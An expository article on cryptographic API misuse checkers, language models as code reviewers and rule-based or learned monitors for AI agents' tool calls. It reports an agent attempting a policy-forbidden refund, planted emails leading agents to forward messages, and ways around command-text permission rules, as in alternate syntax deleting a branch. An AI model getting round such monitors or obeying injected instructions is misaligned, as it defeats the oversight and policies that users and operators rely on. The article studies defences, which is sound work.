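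Piccolboni and colleagues compared CRYLOGGER with CryptoGuard on 150 popular Android apps, then reverse-engineered the apps to check whether the code CryptoGuard flagged could ever run. For four rules about network connections, between 22.5% and 59.3% of CryptoGuard's warnings were false alarms, depending on the rule. For example, CryptoGuard flagged many apps because they included a library with a test class, HttpTesting, that contains an unencrypted web address, although none of the apps used the class. The researchers counted a warning as false only if they found no route to the code from the app's own package, so they may have missed some false alarms.

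Observing execution also reveals facts that are hard to find in a single app's code. Encryption often needs a fresh starting value, called an initialization vector, for each message. CRYLOGGER's logs showed that about 30% of the apps in the study shared the same sequence of keys and initialization vectors, which came from a popular advertising library.

CRYLOGGER can only check code that runs. Piccolboni and colleagues operated the apps with random taps, swipes and text, which executed about a quarter of the lines in each app's main code. On a benchmark of small programs, CRYLOGGER raised no false alarms but missed 19 misuses, each triggered only by a particular input.

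Running an app does not show what the app uses a hash for, either. CRYLOGGER flagged 99.1% of 1,780 apps for using broken hash functions, but the researchers acknowledge that some of those uses are harmless.

They had more success with random numbers. Java's ordinary random number generator is fine for shuffling a playlist but too predictable for making encryption keys. CRYLOGGER found that 99.7% of the apps used a generator of this kind, which is little evidence of how secure they are. A narrower rule in CRYLOGGER checks whether an app's keys are random enough, partly by looking up which generator produced them. Only 36.1% of the apps broke that rule. Piccolboni and colleagues recommend the narrower rule because it accounts for how the app uses the number.

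Zhang and colleagues propose something similar for hashes. A tool could follow the hash forward through the program and warn only if the hash reaches something related to security. In the MD5 example, this could distinguish the table of users from the cache.

But sometimes the purpose isn't in the program. Apache Phoenix, a database system, lets users compute MD5 hashes of table columns. Its developers told Zhang and colleagues that this feature does not need a cryptographic hash. That is true if people use it to compare records, but someone could also use it on a column of passwords, and no analysis of Phoenix's code would show whether anyone does.

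### Rewritten flaws and unknown purposes

Rule-based checkers also miss violations that their rules ought to cover. *Why Crypto-detectors Fail* (Ami, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) tests this with a system called MASC, which automatically generates compilable, insecure variants of known misuses and inserts them into real applications. The researchers then run a checker on the altered applications to see which variants it misses.

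Ami and colleagues tested nine checkers, including CogniCrypt and CryptoGuard, on 20,303 misuse variants generated by MASC. They examined a sample of the undetected variants and identified 19 flaws in the checkers. Several checkers shared flaws, so there were 76 instances in total. In 31 of them, the checker missed even the simplest form of the misuse. The other 45 appeared only when MASC wrote the misuse in a different form.

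Ami and colleagues report finding code similar to those variants in real applications for 17 of the 19 flaws. Some of it came from developers who were trying to get insecure code past an automatic check. The toolmakers disagreed about which variants their checkers should handle. The developers of Xanitizer, a commercial checker, wanted to detect whatever static analysis can readily compute, however rare it is. The team behind two of the other checkers wanted evidence that a variant was common in real code before changing their tools.

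Misses of this kind can be fixed, at least one by one. A rewritten misuse does the same thing as the original, so the evidence is in the code and a better analysis can find it. Ami and colleagues wrote three patches for CryptoGuard, and its developers accepted them all. The tested versions date from around 2020, so the tools may have improved since.

The MD5 problem is different because the same code can be dangerous in one program and harmless in another. As with the identical delete commands, analyzing the call alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

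Telling them apart takes further evidence, such as where the hash goes or what the developer says it is for. One project that Wickert and colleagues contacted responded by documenting its insecure usage. Such a note helps people who read the code, but it would not help CogniCrypt, which analyzes compiled Java programs, because compiling removes comments.

### The case for strict rules

One response is to ban MD5 everywhere, whatever it is used for. Then nobody has to judge the purpose, which developers sometimes get wrong. Piccolboni and colleagues examined 28 apps by hand and found 14 that were open to attack. Some stored users' email addresses or the answers to their security questions with weak encryption. The true rate among popular apps is probably lower, since the researchers picked half of the 28 for their popularity and high number of violations. They also concede that developers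 may consider some of the attacks out of scope, for instance those that require first breaking into the phone's private storage.

A correct judgment about code may become wrong when the code is reused elsewhere. If a developer copies the hash() method from the cache program into a login page, the page will still work, even though the method may not be safe there. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research that found insecure cryptographic code from Stack Overflow in 196,403 Android apps. Libraries spread flaws in the same way, and their developers cannot know every purpose the code will serve. Rahaman and colleagues found that about 95% of the violations in the Android apps they studied came from libraries bundled with the apps' own code.

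Test code can also end up in production. Apache CloudStack, a system for running cloud services, appears to have accidentally included hard-coded keys from its tests in its production code. Misuses in test code are therefore harder to dismiss, although CRYLOGGER's results show that much bundled test code never runs.

Strict rules also have drawbacks. Apache Tomcat, a web server, had to keep MD5 in one of its login methods because the major browsers did not support anything stronger. Wickert and colleagues point out that unnecessary warnings may also make developers less willing to use a checker at all. Developers who have dismissed many warnings about checksums may well dismiss one about passwords too.

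Strict rules are therefore easiest to justify for new code, where choosing a better hash function is easy and nobody yet depends on the old one. They are harder to justify for an old checksum that thousands of stored files rely on. Either way, a warning from such a rule shows only that the code requests MD5. Similarly, the finding that 88% of projects misuse cryptographic APIs is based on violations of CogniCrypt's rules, and an unknown number of those violations put nobody at risk.

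## Language models that judge what code is meant to do

A language model reads source code as text, including the comments and the names that developers choose for their own functions and variables. The checkers described so far make little use of these, although they often reveal what the code is for. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MCP Does Not Stand for Misuse Cryptography Protocol*, give two Python functions as an example, slightly shortened here:

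```python
def checksum(file_path):
    data = open(file_path, "rb").read()
    return hashlib.md5(data).hexdigest()

def store_password(password):
    return hashlib.md5(password.encode()).hexdigest()
```

As in the earlier example of the password table and the web cache, both functions make the same call to MD5, but only the one that stores passwords is clearly flawed. A human reader can tell which is which from the functions' names. A language model can too, because its training data contained many similarly named functions, as well as discussions of how to store passwords safely.

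Names and comments can also be vague, outdated or wrong, and some relevant facts appear nowhere in the code. For instance, a model that sees only the `checksum` function would have to guess whether an attacker could supply the files it reads, because that depends on how people use the program.

Yan and colleagues write that classifying such calls correctly requires reasoning about intent, but their tool contains no language model. It follows data through the program, much as Zhang and colleagues proposed for hashes. They ran it on 9,403 servers that offer tools to AI agents through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. Of the 720 servers with cryptographic code, the tool flagged 142, and a manual review confirmed them all.

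It missed one server whose code wrapped MD5 in a helper function and combined secret keys with other text before hashing them. A language model might have caught this because the helper was named `md5`. But the code seems to follow HTTP digest authentication, a login scheme in which the other side chooses the hash function, so the developer may have had no alternative.

### Requirements that nobody states

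A developer's request is better evidence of intent than a function name, but it usually leaves a lot out. In *From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes*, Lu, Spero and colleagues (2026) asked two models to write Java programs for 12 security tasks, such as deriving an encryption key from a password. The basic prompt described the task without stating any security requirements. Of the resulting programs that compiled and used the right API, 36.6% of those by GPT-5.5 and 58.5% of those by the older Llama-3.3-70B misused a security API.

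The researchers then added a general instruction to write secure, modern code. This lowered GPT-5.5's misuse rate by 18.9 percentage points, or about half, so the model could evidently avoid many of these misuses but did not do so without the instruction. Llama's rate fell by only 5.2 points.

When the prompt instead included descriptions of known misuses, the researchers found no misuses in GPT-5.5's 1,016 valid programs. However, the descriptions covered the same 13 kinds of misuse the researchers checked for, so this result provides little evidence about other kinds. GPT-5.5 also ran with reasoning turned off and got only one attempt at each program. A coding agent that can test and revise its work might do better.

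A model that reviews code has to infer the same unstated requirements. If it assumes that every hash must withstand an attacker, it will flag harmless checksums, but if it assumes that too few must, it will miss real flaws.

### Valid calls that do the wrong thing

Models also sometimes use a valid API element that is wrong for the task, which Zhuo and colleagues call "intent misuse" in *Identifying and Mitigating API Misuse in Large Language Models*. In their example, a method named `farthest` has to find the point farthest from a reference point, so it needs the length of each vector. The model called `abs`, which makes each component positive. For the vector (3, −4), `abs` returns (3, 4), whereas the length is 5.

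To find such errors, the researchers took 3,000 Python APIs and 3,000 Java APIs from open-source code. They hid either the method name or the arguments of a call and had three models fill the gap. Two annotators then labelled completions that differed from the developer's original, 3,209 at the method level and 3,492 at the parameter level. Besides intent misuse, they found invented methods and arguments ("hallucinations"), as well as missing and redundant items.

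Intent misuse made up the following shares of the completions that differed from the original:

| Model | Methods, Python | Methods, Java | Arguments, Python | Arguments, Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-7B | 30.4% | 27.0% | 7.4% | 5.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 25.0% | 22.0% | 6.0% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 23.6% | 20.5% | 6.5% | 4.2% |

These are not shares of all the code the models wrote. Most completions matched the original in five of the six tests of method names, and the annotators judged between 17% and 43% of those that didn't match acceptable. Together, the table and the match rates suggest that intent misuse affected between about 3% (Qwen in Python) and 15% (StarCoder in Java) of all method choices. Hallucinations were more common for every model.

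The models are also old, since the experiments began in early 2024, and two of the three are small enough for developers to run on their own machines. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to current models, though the category is still useful.

Earlier classifications of human errors could include intent misuse but did not emphasise it. They sorted errors by what was wrong with the code, such as a call that was missing, redundant or in need of replacement. Calling `abs` on a vector instead of computing its length would fall under "replacement", along with other kinds of wrong call. Zhuo and colleagues gave intent misuse a separate label because they consider it common in model-written code and rarer in human code. It also falls outside benchmarks such as MUBench, since calling `abs` on a vector breaks none of the API's rules.

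The annotators left out the "replacement" category because identifying it requires knowing what the code was meant to do, which a short excerpt may not show. They needed the same knowledge to recognise intent misuse, but could do so partly because they had the developer's original line for comparison. They agreed almost perfectly (a Cohen's kappa of 0.97, where 1 is complete agreement), but a checker reviewing new code would not have an original line.

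### Language models against rule-based tools

Researchers have compared language models with rule-based checkers mainly on cryptographic code. In *ChatGPT's Potential in Cryptography Misuse Detection* (2024), GPT-3.5 Turbo outperformed CryptoGuard after the researchers optimised the model's prompts. Masood and Vargas Martin ran a broader comparison with newer models in *Beyond Rules* (2025).

They give an example of why a model might do better. CryptoGuard flags a Java program that requests "DES", an obsolete cipher, but misses one that requests "des", which Java treats as the same. ChatGPT recognised the lowercase version. GPT-4o-mini also detected DES in a program that wrote "AES" and then replaced the A with a D.

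Masood and Vargas Martin tested GPT-4o-mini and three static tools on two benchmarks, both of which include correct programs as well as misuses:

| Checker | CryptoAPI: misuses found (of 144) | CryptoAPI: correct programs flagged (of 37) | OWASP: misuses found (of 477) | OWASP: correct programs flagged (of 498) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 141 | 37 | 477 | 498 |
| CryptoGuard | 120 | 19 | 437 | 27 |
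| CogniCrypt 4.0.1 | 113 | 28 | 259 | 200 |
| Snyk Code | 93 | 30 | 477 | 498 |

GPT-4o-mini had the highest F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) on CryptoAPI, 87.6% against CryptoGuard's 84.8%, but it flagged every correct program in both benchmarks. Most CryptoAPI programs contain a misuse, so a checker that flagged all 181 would score 88.6%. GPT-4o-mini's score is therefore no evidence that it could tell correct code from incorrect code. On the OWASP benchmark, where about half the programs are correct, CryptoGuard's F1 score was 92.9% and GPT-4o-mini's was 65.7%.

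A third test used 30 programs from MASC, the system that rewrites known misuses in new forms. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku found all 29 misuses but also flagged the only correct program. Gemini 1.5 Flash accepted the correct program and found 23 of the misuses. Of the four models tested, it was also the only one to accept any correct programs in the other two benchmarks, although it was tested on only a small sample of them.

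According to Masood and Vargas Martin, GPT-4o-mini raised false alarms because it habitually recommended best practices even when nothing was wrong, and these recommendations counted as reports of misuse. The model did worse on longer programs, where it tended to give general advice.

Better instructions can reduce false alarms. Zhuo and colleagues gave three models 100 correct code snippets. With a plain prompt, GPT-4o accepted only 3% of them as correct, and Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct accepted none. The researchers then tried a method called Dr.Fix, in which they defined the four kinds of misuse, gave examples, told the model to answer "No Issue" if nothing was obviously wrong, and had it explain any problem before proposing a repair. Acceptance rose to 84% for GPT-4o, 67% for Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct and 46% for Llama 3.1. The new prompt added no information about the developer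 or the program, so many of the original false alarms must have come from the plain prompt.

Results on real code look better for the models. *SAT Comparison*, a web page accompanying a study of language models and static analysis tools, reports that in Apache projects the models together found 17 misuses that CryptoGuard missed, while CryptoGuard found 5 that the models missed. Finding 2 of those 5 required following a long chain of calls. The other 3 were unencrypted web connections, which the models did not consistently treat as misuse. GPT-4 also found 5 previously unknown misuses of kinds that the static tools do not look for.

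This comparison somewhat favours the models, since it combines the findings of several models and compares them with those of a single tool. But it suggests that the two approaches find different flaws. A model can recognise a flaw that nobody has written a rule for, while CryptoGuard is more reliable at following data through many calls.

### What documentation and data add

The comparisons above gave every checker the same code. *Detecting and Fixing API Misuses of Data Science Libraries* (Galappaththi, Ribeiro and Nadi, 2025) tests what happens when a language model gets more information. The paper's tool, DSChecker, prompts a model with Python code and asks whether the code uses a library correctly. The prompt can also include a relevant rule from the library's documentation, details of the data the code processes, or both.

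One of their examples, simplified here, uses SimpleImputer, a tool that fills gaps in a table:

```python
filler = SimpleImputer(strategy="mean")
filled = filler.fit_transform(table)
print(filled[:, 1])
```

The first line is meant to fill each gap with the average of its column. But the second column of this table is empty, so it has no average, and SimpleImputer drops it. The last line then crashes because it refers to a column that no longer exists. The same code would work if that column had even one number in it. A model needs two pieces of information to predict the crash: that SimpleImputer drops empty columns, and that this table has one.

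The researchers tested three models on 38 misuses and a corrected version of each. A detection counted only if the model also explained the problem correctly. Each cell below gives the F1 score for detection, then the share of misuses repaired:

| Model | Code only | With data | With documentation | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 49.4% / 43.6% | 43.0% / 38.5% | 44.0% / 38.5% | 38.7% / 38.5% |
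| GPT-4o | 50.0% / 41.0% | 53.7% / 35.9% | 54.3% / 46.2% | 55.7% / 43.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 52.4% / 46.2% | 49.4% / 35.9% | 56.5% / 46.2% | 61.2% / 51.3% |

Data alone reduced the repair rate of all three models. Documentation alone improved detection for the two larger models, and documentation and data together improved it further. The benefit of both was clearest for misuses that depend on the data, as in the SimpleImputer example. GPT-4o-mini got worse with any extra information. When it was given both for SimpleImputer, its output incorrectly stated that the code could not pass in a whole table.

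The differences are small in absolute terms. Judging from the published percentages, Llama went from 22 correct detections to 26 when given both kinds of information, and GPT-4o went from 20 to 22. Galappaththi and colleagues report that several of the gains are statistically significant, but their test repeatedly drew samples from the same 76 snippets, so it cannot show that the gains would carry over to other code.

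In these tests, the researchers had picked out the relevant rule and variable in advance, which no real user could do, so they also built an agent that could look up documentation and inspect variables itself. With GPT-4o, the agent scored 48.7% for detection, slightly less than GPT-4o had scored with the code alone. Only 40 of the agent's 136 lookups concerned the relevant API or variable, and each documentation lookup returned a full page rather than just the relevant rule.

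### Inferred intent or more information?

Galappaththi and colleagues provide good evidence that facts about the library and the data can help a capable model. They did not tell the models what the developer wanted, so DSChecker's gains cannot come from better evidence of intent. A model does not need such evidence to detect the error in the SimpleImputer example, because the program crashes whatever its purpose.

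The right repair is less clear. The reference solution fills the empty column with 0.0001, which stops the crash, but another developer might want to leave the column out and remove the line that prints it. Galappaththi and colleagues counted a repair as correct if it resolved the original error or produced the correct output. For a crash, several repairs that do different things can meet the first criterion.

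The case that models infer intent is stronger for code like the two MD5 functions, where the names carry information that the call does not. *SAT Comparison* credits the models' precision on real code to a "deeper comprehension of the security context". That may be right, but the models differ from CryptoGuard in many other ways, including how many kinds of flaw they cover. A better test would keep the calls fixed and change only the names, comments or stated purpose. If the verdicts changed with the purpose but not with wording alone, the model would be using evidence of intent.

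Such a test would still measure only how well a model uses the clues it gets. When those clues are missing, a better model can guess more accurately what most developers would want, but this developer may want something else.

### Sorting warnings and writing checkers

More recent work often combines language models with static analysis. In one approach, a conventional tool raises warnings and a model dismisses the false ones. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) found that hybrid techniques removed 94% to 98% of false alarms in tests on Tencent software while keeping recall high.

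In *Using LLMs to Adjudicate Static-Analysis Alerts with Error Reduction Techniques*, Klieber, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) ran models several times on each warning and checked whether the verdicts agreed. On one of their three test suites, they also had the model evaluate the reasoning from each run before choosing a verdict. Three mid-tier reasoning models, including OpenAI's o4-mini, kept at least 98% of the real bugs and dismissed at least 94.8% of the false alarms on every suite.

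If 100 of 1,000 warnings were real, a model with those rates would keep 98 real bugs, lose two, and keep about 47 false alarms. About two-thirds of the remaining warnings would then be real, up from one in ten. Some of the measured accuracy may come from memorization, since o4-mini could often identify the original test cases in a public suite called Juliet even after Klieber and colleagues disguised them. The researchers therefore rely mainly on another suite, for which they had never published their verdicts.

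Those two lost bugs could matter. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) warns that coding agents used to filter security warnings may also suppress real vulnerabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) describes a more cautious design called EVIDENT, and argues that models should "make program analysis practical, not judge warnings in its place". For each warning, a model writes a small program that reproduces the relevant context. A conventional analyzer then tries to prove that the error cannot occur in that program. EVIDENT dismisses the warning only if the proof succeeds and a separate check finds no sign that the model omitted anything that could trigger the error.

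These methods suit errors that either can or cannot happen when a program runs. Klieber and colleagues had a model write programs to trigger the suspected flaws, and their validity check rejected every attempt where the flaw was a false alarm. But these methods could not settle whether an MD5 checksum needs to withstand an attacker, because nobody disputes that the program calls MD5.

Models can also write checkers, which is attractive partly because running a model on every program is slow. GPT-4o-mini took 71 minutes on the OWASP benchmark, while CryptoGuard took 11. *CheckerBench* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 300 real vulnerabilities, each with its fix, and asked them to write a reusable checker for that kind of flaw within 50 minutes. It tested seven models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, in three harnesses.

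On average, 78% of attempts produced a checker that compiled, and 74% produced one that also distinguished the vulnerable code from the fixed version. Only 32% passed the full evaluation, which also limited false alarms on other code and used a language model to judge whether the checker captured the real cause of the flaw. The best combination, Claude Opus 4.8 in the OpenCode harness, passed the full evaluation in 45% of attempts.

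The full evaluation also graded how the agent had worked, so some failed runs may still have produced usable checkers. Without the requirements to follow a good process and finish normally, the pass rate of DeepSeek-V4-Pro in OpenCode rose from 40% to 49%. The same model passed only 13% of tasks when it could not see the results of running its checker.

He and colleagues examined 4,360 failed attempts. Running out of time or other resources accounted for 25%, poor modelling of the flaw for 21% and too many false alarms for 16%. In some cases, an agent planned to analyse the paths through a program but wrote a checker that only matched the form of the code, ignoring the locks and conditions that made it safe or unsafe.

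## Rules and learned patterns applied to agents' tool calls

A harness can check tool calls much as CogniCrypt checks cryptographic code, by comparing them with rules written in advance. Unlike a source-code checker, it checks each call with its actual values just before the call runs, so it avoids the program-analysis errors behind many of the Java detectors' false alarms. But the call still doesn't include the reason it was made.

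### Matching the text of a command

The simplest rules allow or forbid commands according to their text. In Claude Code, for example, the rule `Bash(python:*)` lets the agent run any shell command that starts with `python` without asking the user.

An agent can get around a rule that forbids a command, even by accident. A ban on commands that start with `git push origin --delete` would have stopped the branch deletion described earlier. But `git push origin :login-fix` also deletes the branch from the server, and so does a Python script that runs either command. As Bobadilla and colleagues point out, there are unlimited ways to write a command with the same harmful effect.

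Allow rules are safer because the harness can ask the user about anything that no rule covers, but they are hard to keep narrow. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a documentation page for its Codex agent, recommends allowing precise commands such as `cargo test`, which runs a project's tests, and avoiding rules that cover everything starting with `python` or `curl`. Even `cargo test` executes whatever code the tests contain, and a coding agent can usually edit the tests.

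Many users write broad rules. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands by June 2026. 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which can run almost anything. Nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a broad one if these are shares of all active users, or about half did if they are shares of the rule writers. At some point, 62% of users had also bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

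This is consistent with Jing and colleagues' warning that people will grant broader permissions if they get too many false denials. In auto mode, where a classifier replaces most approval prompts, Claude Code ignores any allow rule so broad that it would let arbitrary code run.

Some teams instead write rules in ordinary prose in a file that the agent reads. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) compared such a file with a gate, a program that blocks forbidden requests before they reach a service. Behind the gate, agents attempted forbidden requests in 5 of 90 steps, 3 times without the rules file and twice with it, and the gate blocked every attempt. In runs without a gate or the rules file, forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45. The numbers are too small to show whether the file changed what agents attempted, but only the gate could stop a request once an agent had made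 it.

### Rules about the order of calls

A refund may be fine after an identity check and wrong before one, so a rule about refunds has to take earlier calls into account. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present a system called Agent-C that enforces rules of this kind. In a simplified version of its rule language, "verify identity before issuing a refund" looks like this:

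```
before(
  refund(order = o), True,
  f: find_user(email = e),
  output(f) != "not found" && owner(o) == output(f)
)
```

The second line names the call that the rule restricts, and `True` means that the rule covers every refund. The third line names the call that must have come earlier. The fourth requires that the earlier call found a user and that this user owns the order. In logical notation, with t and t′ as positions in the trace, the rule is

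∀t: refund(o) at t ⇒ ∃t′ < t: find_user at t′ returned owner(o)

Suppose user 5 owns order 17 and user 9 owns order 18. An agent then proposes these calls in turn:

| Proposed call | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| refund(order 17) | Block | The trace contains no lookup |
| find_user(ana@example.com) | Allow | No rule restricts lookups; the result is user 5 |
| refund(order 17) | Allow | User 5 owns order 17 |
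| refund(order 18) | Block | User 9 owns order 18 |

A rule on the text of a single call could not treat the two requests to refund order 17 differently, because they are identical.

The language has four other basic forms. *After* requires a later call, such as closing a file after opening it. *Seq* requires two calls to happen in a given order. *Forall* restricts every use of a tool, for instance by forbidding deletion of a certain folder, and *Exists* requires at least one call of some kind.

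Before a call runs, Agent-C fetches any facts the rules mention, such as who owns an order, using read-only functions that the tool's developers supply. It provisionally adds the call to the trace and translates the trace and the rules into logical conditions. A solver, a program that determines whether such conditions can all hold at once, then checks whether any continuation of the trace could satisfy every rule. Opening a file passes this check because the agent can still close it later.

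If no continuation would work, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another. With open-weight models, it can back up to the tool's name and resume from there. Companies that host closed models don't expose the necessary probabilities, so Agent-C must prompt those models again from the start. After a set number of failures, it gives the model an error message before the next attempt.

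### What perfect compliance means

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service in which a language model plays the customer. It has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, each group with a written policy. The researchers translated the policies into rules and added 17 adversarial tasks per group, in which the customer wants something the policy forbids. The table gives results without Agent-C, then with it:

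| Agent's model and setting | Runs that broke no rule | Tasks completed within the rules | Adversarial runs that did harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% → 100% | 76.5% → 80.5% | 29.4% → 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% → 100% | 42.0% → 43.5% | 11.8% → 0% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% → 100% | 71.0% → 73.6% | 3.9% → 0% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% → 100% | 38.0% → 42.8% | 2.0% → 0% |
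| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% → 100% | 25.5% → 53.3% | 13.7% → 0% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% → 100% | 17.3% → 35.8% | 5.9% → 0% |

The 100% figures follow from the design, since Agent-C runs only the calls that the solver accepts. They show that the program works as intended, but not that the rules are right.

The rise in completed tasks is more informative. When Agent-C rejects a refund because nobody has checked the customer's identity, the model can do the check and carry on. Some of the gain comes from the scoring, however, because a run that completed the task but broke a rule counted as a failure. With Qwen3-32B, Agent-C took 44% longer than an unrestricted agent on ordinary tasks.

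Even with Agent-C, neither closed model completed more than half of the airline tasks, though they broke no rules. An agent can follow every rule and still not do what the customer wanted, just as a Java program can use an iterator correctly and still delete the wrong accounts.

In one adversarial task, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to make the refund even though its instructions forbade it, and Agent-C blocked the call. The customer's wishes were clear, but the refund violated the shop's policy, which a rule can express without referring to intent.

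A rule translated from a prose policy can omit something the policy allows, though. The shop's policy lets customers identify themselves by email address or by name and postcode, but the rule in the paper's introductory example accepts only the email lookup. Used on its own, that rule would block a customer who had given a valid name and postcode. A Java detector that accepts hasNext() but not isEmpty() raises the same kind of false alarm.

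A rule can also be too loose. The policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the customer's account. The formal version accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card", so somebody else's gift card would pass unless the refund tool itself checks the account.

Some rules also rely on a stand-in for what they are meant to check. A thief who knows Ana's email address can pass the identity check above. Where the policy requires the customer's consent, Kamath and colleagues added a tool called `action_confirmed` that records the customer's approval in the trace. The agent calls this tool itself, so a rule that requires the record seems to depend on the agent understanding the customer correctly.

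Writing the rules can take little work when a prose policy already exists. Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated the retail policy into Agent-C's language, and an agent based on Qwen3-8B did as well with Claude's rules as with the handwritten ones. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one policy and one small model.

### Learning what is normal

Without a written policy, a monitor could learn normal sequences of tool calls from past runs, much as JADET learned call patterns from existing code. Computer security has used this idea since the 1990s. *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 1996) applied it to system calls, the requests a running program makes to the operating system, such as opening a file.

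They began by recording which calls followed which during normal use. In their small example, the normal sequence is

open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close

For each call, the method stores which calls came one, two and three places later. A new sequence differs from the normal one only in its fourth call, which is `open` instead of `mmap`. This produces four pairs that never occurred in the normal sequence, such as `open` directly followed by `open`. A sequence of length L with a look-ahead of k contains k(L − (k + 1)/2) pairs. With L = 8 and k = 3, that is 3 × (8 − 2) = 18 pairs, so the mismatch rate is 4 in 18, or 22%.

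For sendmail, a program that delivers email, Forrest and colleagues built a database of about 1,500 normal pairs from 112 test messages. Other common programs differed from this database in roughly 5% to 32% of their pairs. The method also detected several known attacks on sendmail.

A detector of this kind treats rare behaviour as suspicious by design, whether or not it is wrong. In *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998) distinguish normal behaviour from legal behaviour, which is anything the program's code allows. When the disk is full, for example, a program may run error-handling code that it almost never uses. This is legal, but Hofmeyr and colleagues want the detector to flag it because an administrator would like to know about a full disk.

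That reasoning works for an alarm that somebody will look into, but less well for a monitor that blocks whatever it flags, because the program may need to handle an error.

A hypothetical refund agent shows how a monitor could both raise false alarms and miss misuse. Suppose the agent called `find_user`, `get_order` and `refund`, in that order, in every past run, and the monitor flags any sequence of three consecutive calls absent from those runs. If a customer with two orders asks for a refund on one of them, the agent calls `get_order` twice. Both three-call sequences in this run are new, so the monitor raises a false alarm. If a thief requests a refund using another customer's email address, the agent makes the usual three calls and the monitor misses the misuse.

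Forrest and colleagues acknowledge related limits in their own method. It ignores the values passed to each call, and they expected it to have difficulty detecting an intruder who poses as another user. They also warn that defining normal behavior too narrowly causes false alarms, while defining it too broadly lets unacceptable activity through.

Hofmeyr and colleagues chose to monitor system programs partly because those programs do a limited job that changes little over time, whereas people do many different things and change their habits. A general-purpose agent is more like a person, while an agent that only handles refunds is closer to a system program such as sendmail. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) similarly suggest in *Contextual Agent Security* that anomaly detection may suit predictable events such as system calls better than open-ended tasks that users describe in ordinary language.

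### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider (2000) proves in *Enforceable Security Policies* that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if all it can do is observe each step of a program and terminate the program when the next step would violate a policy. A safety property says that some "bad thing" never happens, and the monitor must be able to recognise the bad thing from a finite part of a single run. The same limit applies to a monitor that can only watch and halt an agent, whether people write its rules or a program learns them.

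One of Schneider's examples is a rule against sending any message after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states. It starts in "no file read" and moves to "file read" when the program reads a file. In the second state, it halts the program if the program tries to send a message.

The rule may be meant to stop the program from leaking what it read, but this kind of monitor cannot enforce exactly that. Whether a message reveals a file's contents depends partly on what the program would have sent if the file had been different, which a single run does not show. The ban on sending is a stricter policy that prevents the leak but also blocks harmless messages. Schneider notes that stricter policies can have this drawback, and that the extreme case is a policy that forbids everything.

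A requirement that something eventually happen also cannot be enforced without a deadline, because it could always still happen later. For Agent-C's *After* rules, the deadline is the end of the run. If an agent tries to finish with a file still open, Agent-C can end the run with an error, but it cannot make the agent close the file. Monitors that can insert or suppress actions can enforce somewhat more than Schneider's class, but they too can act only on what they observe.

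Schneider's theorem limits rules about purpose, although it isn't specifically about purpose. His monitors use only the steps they observe, so two runs with identical steps must get the same verdict. If a monitor records only tool calls, no rule can allow one user's agent to delete remote branches the user wanted gone and block an identical run for a user who wanted to keep them. The earlier limit on judging a single call therefore also applies to whole sequences of calls.

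The limit depends on what the monitor records. If it records the user's request as a step, a rule can refer to the request, but someone or something then has to turn the request into a condition that a program can check.

### Rules written for each task

Tsai and Bagdasarian's system, Conseca, uses a language model to write a separate set of rules for each task a user gives the agent, with a short reason for each rule. Ordinary code then checks every tool call against those rules, so a prompt injection that fools the agent cannot change the result of the check.

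In one example, Alice asks the agent to get her unread work emails and respond to any that are urgent. Conseca's model produces rules like these:

| Tool | Allowed? | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| send_email | Yes | Sender is Alice, recipient is at work.com, subject contains "urgent" |
| delete_email | No | None |

The same call can therefore be allowed for one task and forbidden for another. To protect the rules from attackers, the model that writes them receives only the request and information the developer trusts, such as the names of Alice's contacts and folders, and not the emails themselves.

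In a preliminary test with 20 tasks, an agent without rules completed 14.0 on average and one with Conseca completed 12.0. The agent completed 12.2 under a fixed rule against deletion and none under a fixed rule against all changes. One planted email asked the agent to forward messages about security vulnerabilities. The agent without rules forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort emails. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except the one in which the user had told the agent to do what the urgent emails asked.

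That exception reflects a difficulty with Conseca's design. If a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in a manager's email, the model has to write the rules without access to those tasks. The rules must therefore either allow too much or block steps the agent will need.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by letting the rules change during a run. In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to follow the instructions in an email from Alice. At first, the rules allow only a search for that email. The email contains a request to summarise recent emails and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a messaging service. A language model therefore proposes new rules that also allow the agent to read emails, look up the account and post to Slack.

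Progent uses a solver to compare the old and new rules. If A(P) is the set of calls that the rules P allow, the new rules P′ are a narrowing when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

and an expansion otherwise. Progent applies a narrowing automatically, but an expansion needs approval from the user or from a setting the user has chosen. The change in the example is an expansion. Once the agent has found that the user's Slack name is `alice`, Progent can restrict posts to that name automatically. Later, the agent reads an email with a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker. Even if this fools the model that writes the rules, permission to send email would be another expansion, and the approver can refuse it.

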